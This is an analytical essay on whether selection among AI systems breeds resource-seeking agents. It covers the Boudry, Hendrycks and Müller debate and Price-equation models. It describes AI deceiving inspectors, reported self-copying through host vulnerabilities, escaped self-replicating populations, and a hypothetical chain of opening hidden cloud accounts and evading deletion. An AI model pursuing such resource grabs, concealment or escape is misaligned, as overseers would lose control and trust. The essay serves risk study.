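Dogs are the main example. They differ in temperament, and puppies tend to take after their parents. In many breeds, owners killed dogs that were aggressive towards people, or at least stopped them from breeding. This selection met all of Lewontin's conditions and produced meek, obedient animals. Breeders of fighting dogs used the same process to produce viciousness.

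Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that are plausible only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Ignoring the difference is reasonable when asking whether a population will evolve, but not whether it will become selfish. The objection defeats any argument that infers selfish AI directly from Lewontin's conditions, but it does not settle whether premise 3 of the general argument is true.

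Boudry and Friederich distinguish breeding from blind selection by who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and they go feral if they escape and choose their own mates. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems so far also count as domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. For example, an army that kept whichever AI system was best at killing would have a fully domesticated and very dangerous population.

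Some biologists doubt that human control explains domestication. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 76 and 83 per cent of dogs live outside direct human control. Chickens descend from junglefowl that came to eat from rice fields, and people didn't start eating the birds until more than 500 years later. Larger grains arose because seedlings competed with each other in fields, though they look like an achievement of farmers. The paper defines a domestic population as one that has adapted to surroundings created by people and can't sustain itself anywhere else. This definition covers dogs and maize, but also body lice and probably bed bugs.

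This weakens the case from animals, but Boudry and Friederich need only one clear case in which selection by people produced docility, and modern dog breeds supply it. The bed bug does count against a looser version of their argument, on which AI systems will be friendly because they depend on us. An AI agent that copied itself across rented servers would depend on human power stations and chip factories, and so would be domestic in Lord and colleagues' sense, but it could still be a pest.

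Breeders also get traits they did not want. Selecting lupins that livestock would find tastier also made the plants more vulnerable to insects. Dog breeders who favoured unusual skeletons produced lines that seldom have healthy puppies without a vet's help. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. These cases support the worry that selecting for one trait may bring another with it, but the other trait need not be resource-seeking. Most of these side effects made the plant or animal weaker and more dependent on people, which is the opposite of what the selection argument predicts for AI.

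An AI system might also understand which traits its breeders want and fake them, which no dog can do to the same extent. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so the objection seems to assume what it sets out to explain. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

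The charge of circularity seems too strong. Selection doesn't have to create the variation it acts on, and training can give a model unwanted goals, as it did in the CoinRun experiment. If a few models came out of training with a tendency to mislead inspectors, selection could make that tendency common. But the second half of the reply is harder to answer, because the tendency will spread only if inspectors miss it often enough.

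### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, answered Boudry and Friederich's reassurance in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. They warn that AI systems may soon be able to undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder settings from ecosystem settings, and argue that in an ecosystem setting, copying for its own sake reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs such as those in the digital world Tierra.

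Their distinction is close to the one between domestication and going feral. The disagreement is about how safe the breeder setting is. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, people bred animals and plants for traits that do not affect human control over their reproduction. For example, a cow that gives better milk is no harder to keep in a field. AI developers, by contrast, select for intelligence, and people control other species through superior intelligence. Each success could therefore make the next generation harder to control.

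The biological half of this contrast needs correcting, because the same announcement says that thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals more controllable, so controllability was itself selected for. More accurately, animal breeders selected for obedience and never for the ability to outwit people, whereas AI developers select for both obedience and general ability. Whether control erodes then depends on whether obedience or general ability improves faster, and we can't infer that from the history of cattle.

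In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points to chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now beat every grandmaster but are as easy to switch off as ever. He concludes that greater cognitive ability does not bring a desire for dominance, which would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are good evidence that skill doesn't produce ambition, but poor evidence about control, because nothing they learn would help them get round an administrator. An agent that developers select for finding security holes, persuading customers and running computer systems would have the skills it needs to escape. Boudry is right that selection for intelligence need not produce an inclination to resist control, but Müller and colleagues are right that it is likely to produce the ability, which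 makes even a rare or accidental inclination more dangerous.

In July 2026 PNAS published a letter by Boudry condensing his essay, along with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). The reply adds that people will have to judge complicated AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but says all breeding relied on the phenotype until recently. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes.

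The precedent of animal breeding doesn't fully answer the concern about rare failures. Suppose an AI agent does something disastrous in one task out of a million. Ten thousand tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but if copies of the agent carried out a billion tasks a year, it would happen about a thousand times. Dog breeding never involved identical copies acting at that scale. But testers who never see a failure have no reason to prefer the agents that have it. Judging agents by their behaviour can let a dangerous trait through, but selection will spread the trait only if something else favours it.

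The two sides also disagree about AI deception. Müller and colleagues think deception, whether evolved or trained, gives an AI system leverage over people, which could help it gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry replies that a moth has a stake in its deceptive markings because they affect how many copies of its genes survive. A language model that gives a deceptive answer is usually continuing the kind of story it learned from human writing, and its future does not depend on whether anybody believes the answer.

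For a single answer, that is usually true. But developers keep or discard whole versions of a model, partly according to how users rate them. If users prefer a version that tells them what they want to hear, its misleading answers help determine what the developer builds next. The feedback loop that Boudry finds missing can therefore run through people's choices. He argues that the loop currently works against deception, since laboratories retrain models when they catch it, and he cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests. But one would expect better scores whether models were becoming more honest or selection favoured models that do well on tests. Telling these explanations apart requires an independent check on behaviour outside the tests.

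### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues think selection among openly released AI models looks less like one farmer breeding animals and more like ecology. Anyone can copy and modify such a model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. A company might select for docility, but a social media platform might then select for holding users' attention, and a criminal for getting past filters.

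Boudry answers that animal and plant breeding was always like this. Thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the crops of the Middle Ages, often without consciously selecting them. He adds that having many breeders with different tastes should make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dog breeders produced both greyhounds and dachshunds.

How well this works depends on whether the breeders' different purposes favor any of the same traits. Suppose a hundred firms each tune the same open model for a different job, and in every job the agent does slightly better if it claims more computing power than its task needs. The agents will come to differ in most respects, but every lineage will claim more computing power. This would be instrumental convergence among the breeders' purposes, even if no agent planned it. If extra computing power helps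 in only some of the jobs, diversity would protect people as Boudry expects.

Variety among breeders also does not prevent the worst case. The typical AI system may reflect the average breeder's wishes, but one escaped system is enough to start a population, and a single careless or malicious person could release it even if everyone else were responsible.

Boudry does not deny that bad actors could breed harmful AI systems. He compares them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive, and says the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution. Müller and colleagues blur this distinction when they ask who was controlling whom as people bred cannabis for more THC, its intoxicating ingredient. Boudry thinks such talk adds nothing, because the breeders' wishes already explain the result. In his paper with Friederich, he says the same of the idea that a cocker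 spaniel's genes trick people into breeding it by giving it floppy ears.

Boudry has the better explanation of cannabis and spaniels. But an agent can seek resources without being selfish, because it can seek them for its owner. Breeders select for what suits them, and bystanders have no say. The owner of a trading agent may be happy for it to take money, data and computing power from everybody else. Controlled breeding could therefore produce a lot of resource-seeking, though the agents would stop when their owners wanted them to, as long as the owners could still stop them.

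### Populations that escape

There is much less disagreement about the ecosystem setting. Boudry, Friederich, Hendrycks, and Müller and colleagues all accept that open competition among AI systems that copy themselves without human approval would be dangerous. Boudry thinks AI systems will probably escape into such competition eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the subject in animals, notes that domestication is not always one-way. Australia's dingoes descend from domestic dogs that evolved to live without people.

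Escaped AI systems would start out with the traits that people had given them. One reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Those traits would help at first, but how long they lasted would depend on whether docile agents copied themselves as fast as the others.

Trying to remove an escaped population could make it harder to control. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control over evolving AI would similarly select for the ability to evade it, and Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI systems very hard to eradicate. The same effect can occur on a small scale without any escape, as in the earlier example of the two invoice programs, where the administrators' clear-outs favoured the one that was harder to remove.

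Imperfect control can still succeed if the population dies out before resistance appears. People have eradicated one human infectious disease, smallpox, which Boudry mentions in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), without catching every case at once. Suppose 1,000 escaped agents each make two new copies a week, and defenders then delete 80 per cent of all the agents. Each agent leaves 0.6 survivors on average, so the population shrinks, making about 5,000 new copies before it disappears. If one new copy in 100,000 is resistant, the chance that a resistant agent ever appears is only about 5 per cent. If the defenders removed only 60 per cent each week, the population would grow, and resistance would almost certainly appear eventually.

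These odds assume that resistance arises by chance. Szathmáry's institute emphasises that AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, so they would not have to wait for lucky mutations. An agent that studied the defenders' methods and rewrote its own code could easily become resistant despite these odds. But that agent would be planning, so the more the selection argument relies on such abilities to make AI evolution fast, the more it depends on agents that plan, an assumption it was meant to avoid.

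Boudry and Friederich go further, arguing that AI systems clever enough to design their successors would have no reason to leave their evolution to blind selection, so even an escape from human control need not lead to a Darwinian contest. This seems right for a single system or a group that can make binding agreements, but it is less convincing for many rivals. Each could design its own successors but not its rivals', and those that designed the most competitive successors might still take over. Selection would then continue, but among variants produced by design rather than by chance.

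Boudry does not expect an escape to end in catastrophe. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. Computer viruses, which he considers the closest thing to feral AI, have been in an arms race with security software for decades. Some mutate their own code, but defenders have always caught up well before every computer was infected. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones.

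The comparison with parasites depends on AI systems needing people, which may not last. A parasite that kills off its only host dies too, and people have similar protection while AI systems need them to run power stations and make chips. But a competitor for the same land or food gains when its rival disappears, and Müller and colleagues are mainly concerned with competition for resources that people need to survive. Boudry himself mentions that early humans helped to exterminate several species of large animals. He regards this as an exception, because a uniquely intelligent species faced large, dumb ones, whereas feral AI systems would also have to face domesticated AI systems. His optimism therefore depends on the defenders having AI that is at least roughly as capable as the attackers' and that stays loyal.

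Survival is also a low standard. Measles, which according to Lord and colleagues most likely came from a virus of domestic cattle, infected nearly every child until vaccines arrived, but it never came close to wiping out its human hosts. Selection favours whatever spreads a virus, whether the harm to the host is slight or enormous.

Computer viruses are a closer comparison in some ways, but most of them lack the variation that evolution needs. Their history is therefore better evidence about defending against human programmers than about defending against an evolving population. It is still useful, because the defenders kept up with intelligent opponents.

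### How near the danger is

The July 2026 letter and reply are mostly about timing. In his letter, Boudry calls Müller and colleagues' view of how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated". In his longer essay, he examines their most advanced example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which programming agents produce modified versions of themselves. He counts it as breeding because people still chose the programming tests that determine which agents have descendants.

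Müller and colleagues reply that current AI systems have copied themselves in experiments without explicit instruction, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They say this is not yet a result of evolution, but could make an ecosystem setting possible. Boudry's answer does not address these experiments. They weaken the claim that people necessarily control all AI reproduction, since that control now seems to depend more on keeping computers secure. They don't show a population evolving, which would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways and keep finding computers to run on over many generations.

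The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach humans, and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. His biological point is a good one, and even his opponents accept it. The virus arrived with adaptations that a newly escaped AI system would still have to evolve, unless it had gained equivalent abilities from its training.

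Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, by which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that precaution also harms people, citing the opposition to nuclear power and to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Both arguments are about how to respond to an uncertain danger, and neither is evidence of how likely it is.

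Hendrycks thinks that market competition already resembles wild evolution. Boudry and Friederich think that it is still a form of breeding, because customers, regulators and courts can all reward safety, and they point to aviation and nuclear power as competitive industries that became safer. Boudry reads Müller and colleagues as saying that AI is not yet evolving in the wild but that research is moving in that direction. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, a market can be more or less Darwinian. A market in which buyers can see how an agent behaves, and pay for the damage it does, is close to breeding. It moves towards blind selection as agents' behaviour becomes harder to observe and more of the damage falls on other people.

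Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to turn the distinction between breeders and ecosystems into something that regulators could check. Their commentary, also in PNAS, proposes asking whether an AI system in use contains a working evolutionary loop. An assessor would look for five things:

- The system can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist from one version to the next.
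- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging models or self-modification.
- Something selects among the variants, whether that is a benchmark, market performance or success at evading controls.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or cloud computing account.

Developers of high-impact agents would also keep records of each system's lineage, and would not release agents that could obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Checking for the five features is more useful than asking how intelligent a system is, because a fairly simple agent could pass on its traits and spread. Some of O'Connor's worries about measurement still apply, since a system may have a little of all five features and it is unclear how much of each should count.

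The test also suits ecosystems better than breeding that goes wrong. The hard-to-remove invoice program hardly varied and could not copy itself; staff cloned it. An assessor would probably have found no evolutionary loop in the program, even though it was on its way to outnumbering its rival ten to one. To catch such a case, the assessor would have to count the staff who copied the program and the administrators who deleted it as part of the loop.

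## How strong selection must be: the mathematics

An assessor could use a checklist like Rana and Singh's to establish that a population of AI systems can evolve, but not how far or how fast it will change. Resource-seekers might take over one such population in nine rounds of copying, need 2,200 rounds in another, and die out in a third. The outcome depends on a few numbers, and the Price equation shows how they combine.

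### The equation

The population geneticist George Price published the equation in 1970. It describes how the average value of a trait changes over one round of copying. It divides the population into types, numbered by $i$. Type $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population and has trait value $z_i$. Its fitness $w_i$ is the average number of copies each member leaves in the next round, counting the member itself if it is still there. A bar marks an average over the whole population and a prime marks a value in the next round, so $z_i'$ is the average trait value among the descendants of type $i$.

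Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the result in a few lines. Types that leave more copies than average gain ground, so the descendants of type $i$ make up a share

$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

of the next round. The change in the average trait is then

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(z_i' - z_i).$$

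Substituting the first line into the second, and using the definition of covariance, gives the usual form:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term is the part due to selection. The covariance is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies, and it grows if the trait varies more or has a larger effect on copying.

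The second term covers everything that makes descendants differ from the agents they came from, such as copying errors and retraining. E is an average over the population in which members that leave more copies count for more, because they pass on their changes more often. Queller (2017) notes in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* that biologists often call this term biased transmission. It measures the "developmental bias" that Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions rule out and Hendrycks's main text leaves out.

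The Price equation applies even when nothing reproduces. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, retells one of Price's examples, in which a shopper picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. Each apple picked counts as its own descendant. The apples in the basket are better on average than those in the shop, so the first term is positive. The second term is zero unless handling bruises the fruit.

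### A hundred agents

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, of which 10 seek resources. Each resource-seeker leaves 1.3 copies per round on average, and each of the others leaves 1.0. If resource-seekers have a trait value of 1 and the others have 0, the average trait value is the resource-seekers' share of the population.

Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.03. For a trait that agents either have or lack, the covariance is the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in fitness, or 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027. If copying is perfect, the second term is zero, and the share rises by 0.027/1.03, or about 0.026, from 10 to 12.6 per cent. The ratio of resource-seekers to other agents starts at one to nine and is multiplied by 1.3 each round, so resource-seekers become the majority in the ninth round.

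Now suppose the developers retrain the agents every round, and a fifth of the resource-seekers' copies no longer seek resources. Selection still adds 2.6 percentage points, but the second term subtracts 0.1 × 1.3 × 0.2/1.03, or 2.5 points, so the share only reaches 10.1 per cent. It keeps rising slowly and levels off near 13 per cent, where the two terms cancel.

If the developers instead find and withdraw a quarter of the resource-seekers each round, each one leaves on average 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975 copies, fewer than an ordinary agent. The selection term turns negative, and their share falls from 10 to 5 per cent in about 30 rounds.

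| What the developers do each round | Share after one round | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6% | Nearly all; passes half in round 9 |
| Retrain a fifth of the resource-seekers' copies | 10.1% | About 13% |
| Retrain a quarter | 9.5% | None |
| Withdraw a fifth | 10.4% | Nearly all; passes half in round 57 |
| Withdraw a quarter | 9.8% | None |

Retraining a fifth of the copies and withdrawing a fifth both leave each resource-seeker with an average of 1.04 copies that share its habit. Withdrawal delays the takeover, but retraining prevents it, because the retrained copies join the ordinary agents and keep their numbers growing too. This is a reason to retrain agents rather than withdraw them, as long as retraining removes the habit instead of hiding it.

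Premise 4 of the general argument was that nothing removes resource-seeking as fast as selection spreads it. In this population, removal matches selection at about 23 per cent per round, since 1.3 × 0.77 is almost exactly 1. Developers who retrain or withdraw a larger share of the resource-seeking agents each round will eventually get rid of the trait.

### How much selection pressure?

Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, once compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. In Metzger's view there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and rivals can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that this leaves out how much pressure there is. For selection to build complex adaptations, he argued, a population needs:

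- members that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a persistent correlation between the two
- characteristics that pass faithfully down long lines of descent
- births frequent enough to renew much of the population
- many rounds in which all of this stays true.

Most of this is Lewontin's list with words like "substantial" and "frequent" added, and the hundred agents give some idea of the sizes involved.

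If a share $p$ of the agents have a trait, its variation is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 when 10 per cent have the trait, reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half do, and is zero when all or none do. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first. From 1 per cent, the resource-seekers would gain only 0.3 percentage points in the first round. But their ratio to the other agents would still grow by a factor of 1.3 each round. They would become a majority in round 18 if they started at 1 per cent, and in round 53 if they started at one in a million.

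Chance matters when there are very few resource-seekers. If the number of copies each one leaves follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.3, a single resource-seeker's line has about a 58 per cent chance of dying out. With ten resource-seekers, the chance that all their lines die out is below 1 per cent.

The size of the trait's effect on copying matters much more than its reliability. Yudkowsky stresses that the equation contains a covariance, not a correlation. He imagines a tiny machine that copies itself in 999.99999 seconds when its rivals take 1,000. Even if this advantage were perfectly reliable, it would amount to only one part in a hundred million. Likewise, if the resource-seekers left 1.001 copies instead of 1.3, the trait would still predict copying perfectly, but they would need about 2,200 rounds to become the majority.

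The larger a trait's advantage, the less reliably copies need to keep it. A trait with a 30 per cent advantage can survive if up to 23 per cent of copies lose it each round, whereas a trait with a 3 per cent advantage disappears if more than 2.9 per cent do. Developers can therefore easily cancel a small advantage, even by accident. But suppose the advantage is 30 per cent, and retraining removes the trait from a quarter of the resource-seekers' copies while also giving it to one in every hundred copies of the ordinary agents. The trait then settles at about 13 per cent of the population instead of dying out, so a low rate of accidents in training can maintain a supply of resource-seekers that selection and retraining would otherwise have eliminated.

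The number of rounds available depends on what counts as a round. A round might last a week for agents that staff clone whenever they need one, and a year for new models. Nine rounds would take about two months in the first case and nine years in the second.

The example assumes that each round of copying replaces the whole population. If each round replaced only a tenth of it, resource-seekers would need about 80 rounds instead of nine to exceed half the population. For the same reason, Yudkowsky suggests counting generations by the fraction of the population that is newly created, rather than in whole numbers.

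He also describes a way to deliberately reduce variation. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed encrypting the instructions that self-copying machines carry, so that a single wrong bit would scramble all of them. A machine with a copying error would leave no working descendants. Developers could similarly check each copy of an AI system against a digital fingerprint of the original. This would stop accidental changes, but much of the variation among AI agents comes from people fine-tuning and configuring them on purpose. The check would not catch those changes if the person making them also updated the fingerprint.

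### One-step sorting and cumulative selection

The takeover in the example takes many rounds, but it is still one-step sorting because every agent at the end is of a kind that was there at the start. Sorting can fill the population with the best of the original kinds, but it can't produce a better kind, just as Mann's shopper can't pick an apple better than the best one in the shop.

Cumulative selection can go beyond the best early variant, but it takes much longer. By Yudkowsky's figures, a new gene with a 3 per cent advantage has roughly a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all and, if it does, takes 768 generations to spread through the population. A standard approximation, twice the natural logarithm of the population size divided by the advantage, gives the same number for a population of 100,000. A second gene that is useful only alongside the first can't start to spread until the first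 is common. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a companion to Yudkowsky's post, describes how an improved version of the first gene then comes to depend on the second, and how this process continues for millions of years.

An AI population might go through a similar sequence. Agents that open extra cloud accounts spread first. Once they are common, splitting the bills so that nobody notices them becomes useful, and after that, perhaps, moving between accounts when somebody does notice. Each new habit must spread through the population in turn, and the earlier habits must survive every later round of retraining.

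For traits that vary by degree, animal breeders calculate the change in one generation by multiplying the selection differential by the heritability, a formula Queller derives from the Price equation. Suppose agents on average request 10 per cent more computing power than they need, while those that leave descendants request 20 per cent more, so the differential is 10 points. With a heritability of one half, the next generation will request about 15 per cent more than it needs, and with a heritability of one tenth, about 11 per cent more. At the lower heritability, selection of the same strength therefore takes about five times as long to produce the same change. In practice the formula is reliable only for short-term predictions.

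Corporations do badly on Yudkowsky's list because they pass on so few of their traits. A spin-off may resemble its parent, but it cannot get a copy of the parent's chief executive. If a company hardly resembles its ancestor from four generations back, selection before then has had no lasting effect. DNA, by comparison, has about one copying error per hundred million letters in each generation. Incompetent corporations do fail, which makes competent ones easier to find, but Yudkowsky considers this closer to the way long-lived stars are easier to find in the night sky, even though stars don't evolve parts that help them burn longer.

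He puts the difference in bits, where each bit cuts the possibilities in half. People design features of companies that take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, and bankruptcy adds a handful. The hundred agents fit this picture. Taking a trait from a tenth of the population to all of it narrows the field by a factor of ten, which is 3.3 bits. Selection on that scale could decide which of a few ready-made designs prevails, but could not have written any of them. (Whether real firms inherit more than Yudkowsky allows is partly a matter for the productivity data.)

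Bostrom replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He accepted that the conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but pointed out that selection can have important results without producing any. In his first example, each nanobot in a self-copying population has a separate circuit that stops it from copying when it has made enough. A mutation in one nanobot disables the circuit in its descendants. The mutation has only broken a part, but the mutant's line now grows exponentially. If it doubled every hour, it would number about a trillion after 40 hours. Bostrom's other example comes from the economist Robin Hanson's model of a race to colonise space. Colonists who burn up resources to travel faster may be very rare at first, but they will eventually dominate the frontier because the fastest colonists are the ones who reach it.

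Bostrom's reply seems right, and it preserves much of the selection argument. The argument's conclusion is that resource-seeking becomes common, and one-step sorting can make it common in a few rounds if the advantage is large. AI systems can also start with complex abilities from training, so they do not need millions of years to acquire them.

But it limits what selection can explain. In Bostrom's first example, an engineer had already built a machine capable of covering the planet, and selection only removed its brake. If AI agents are skilled at acquiring money and avoiding deletion, one-step sorting can explain why such agents are common, but their skill has to come from training, design or the agents' own planning. The selection argument doesn't have to assume that agents plan in order to explain what spreads, but it is much less clear that it can explain how such capable agents came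 to exist without any planners.

### Why the equation predicts nothing by itself

The Price equation is an identity, true of any two populations whose members we can match as ancestors and descendants. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have dismissed it as the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to make sure you score one more goal than your opponent. Frank, who himself called it a mathematical tautology in 1995, replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting quantities in equivalent forms. A new form is useful if it separates things we would otherwise confuse, as this one separates selection from changes in transmission.

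He agrees that the equation cannot forecast anything without the fitnesses. In the example, 1.3 was an assumption. One could instead observe the share rising from 10 to 12.6 per cent with perfect copying and infer that resource-seekers had left 1.3 times as many copies as the others, but neither calculation explains why they left more.

The result of the first round also doesn't determine what happens in later rounds. Suppose the resource-seekers gain by taking computing power from agents that don't defend theirs. As victims become scarcer, the advantage might shrink steadily, from 0.3 when the resource-seekers have a 10 per cent share to zero when they have half. Their share after the first round would be 12.6 per cent, the same as if the advantage were constant, but it would then approach half without passing it. Someone who measured the advantage only in the first round and assumed it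 was constant would wrongly predict a complete takeover.

The first term also includes the effects of luck. If a fire in a data centre destroyed 45 of the 90 ordinary agents and none of the others, the resource-seekers' share would rise to 18 per cent. The whole rise would appear in the selection term, even though the fire had nothing to do with resource-seeking. So a positive covariance in real data is evidence for premise 3 only if there is some reason to think that the trait caused the difference in copying.

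### Why fitness need not rise

It is tempting to assume that selection at least makes a population better at surviving and spreading. The biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem seems to say so. Put fitness itself in the place of the trait, assume perfect copying, and the Price equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w},$$

which can't be negative. Among the hundred agents, average fitness goes from 1.03 to about 1.038 in the first round.

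This can fail in two ways. First, the environment can change, often because of selection itself. Queller gives the example of a population with too many females, in which mothers who produce sons have an advantage. As these mothers become more common, their sons face more competitors and the advantage shrinks. Fisher called such effects a deterioration of the environment and left them out of his theorem.

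For AI agents, the simplest such limit is computing power. If the company's servers have room for exactly 100 agents, average fitness has to be 1 in every round. At first, each resource-seeker leaves 1.26 copies while each of the others leaves 0.97, so the resource-seekers take over just as before. Once they are the whole population, each leaves one copy. They then last no better than the agents they displaced did, and they may use far more electricity.

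Effects that fall on everyone equally make no difference to selection. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because those without it benefit just as much. Likewise, if the resource-seekers caused a scandal and the government removed half of every kind of AI agent, their share of the population would not change. Selection would discourage the behaviour only if the penalty fell more heavily on the agents responsible.

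Fitness can also fail to rise because copying is imperfect. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes an effect from biology called survival of the flattest. An extremely fit design that most small changes would ruin can lose to a less fit design whose altered descendants still work. Experiments on viruses have confirmed this. Similarly, an AI agent whose method of getting resources breaks whenever its model is updated might lose to one with a cruder method that survives every update.

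Harris then replaces random mutation with AI systems that design their own successors, which may have little in common with their designers. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its descendants receive, which people decide. In this model fitness can rise or fall. For example, if each program designs a single successor slightly less fit than itself, fitness falls towards zero because there are no rivals for selection to favour.

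Harris proves that fitness does rise to its highest reachable level under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that makes only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness earlier programs achieved, even through a run of bad designs. Software seems well suited to this, since a developer can keep an old version and go on running it. But fitness in the theorem means whatever people choose to reward with computing power, so a population at maximum fitness could be full of docile agents or greedy ones.

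### How selection runs out

A trait can also stop spreading because one of the quantities has fallen to zero, which happens when there is enough slack. A company with money and servers to spare might keep every agent it has and order the same number of new copies of each. The agents would still differ in how much they seek resources, but those differences would not affect copying, so the covariance would be zero. Selection would start again if the budget tightened.

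A monopoly removes the variation that selection acts on, because no rivals remain once one agent or firm has displaced all the others. Selection may continue inside the monopoly, though. Frank explains that Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton applied the equation to groups within groups, where the second term for a group can contain another Price equation for its members. A firm that bought every competitor would therefore end selection between firms, but its departments might still copy some agents more than others, which could change the firm's character.

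When resources run out, births stop. Yudkowsky points out that limited resources don't guarantee evolution, since a large part of the population has to keep dying to make room. A population that only grows soon runs out of resources. The visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a machine the size of a single atom, doubling each generation, would use them all up after 266 generations, about a third of the time Yudkowsky's gene needs to spread. Hanson's colonists also face a limit, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach.

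None of these endings is necessarily good for people. Yudkowsky finds it frightening that nanomachines might eat the Earth and then stay there, going through less than one more generation before the Sun dies. When selection stops, whatever is ahead tends to stay ahead. Stopping before resource-seekers become common would protect people from this kind of selection, but stopping later would make their prevalence permanent.

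### When growth and persistence pull apart

The general argument concludes that resource-seeking and persistence both become common. Instrumental convergence gives one reason to expect both together, since a planner wants resources and wants to survive to use them. Selection doesn't guarantee that they occur together, because fitness depends on both how well an agent lasts and how many new copies it leaves, and an agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

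An agent that spreads easily can outnumber one that is hard to remove while budgets allow new copies, then fall behind when they don't. In a hypothetical example, administrators delete half the copies of the first agent each round, but every copy also produces 0.8 new ones, so the agent's fitness is 1.3. They delete only 5 per cent of the second agent's copies, and each copy produces 0.1 new ones, for a fitness of 1.05. Starting from 100 copies of each, the first agent has nearly 1,400 copies after ten rounds and the second about 160. The company then freezes its budget, and nobody makes new copies for five rounds, though the deletions continue. About 43 copies of the first agent are left, and 126 of the second. Which trait selection favours therefore depends on market conditions as well as on the agents.

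In Harris's model, a lineage's long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of its fitness across rounds, rather than the arithmetic mean. Fitness multiplies from round to round, so a single very bad round can cancel several good ones.

Suppose resource-seekers each leave 1.3 copies in an ordinary round but only 0.3 in every fifth round, when the authorities crack down. Their numbers shrink by 14 per cent over every five rounds, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 0.3 is about 0.86, even though their average fitness of 1.1 is higher than the ordinary agents' steady 1.0. A hundred of them would fall to 21 after 50 rounds. If more restrained agents left 1.1 copies in ordinary rounds and 0.9 in crackdowns, their fitness would average only 1.06, but a hundred of them would grow to nearly 1,600 in the same time.

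Biologists call this bet-hedging: a lineage gives up some average success in return for fewer disasters. A lineage can also hedge by varying its offspring. Some desert plants produce seeds that sprout in different years, so that one drought can't kill them all. A lineage of agents could do something similar if half the copies sought resources and half didn't, whatever their parents did. It would leave 1.15 copies per agent in ordinary rounds and 0.65 in crackdowns, and a hundred agents would become about 360 after 50 rounds. Passing on the trait unreliably would therefore help this lineage, which would grow even though a lineage of only resource-seekers would shrink and one of only ordinary agents would stay the same size.

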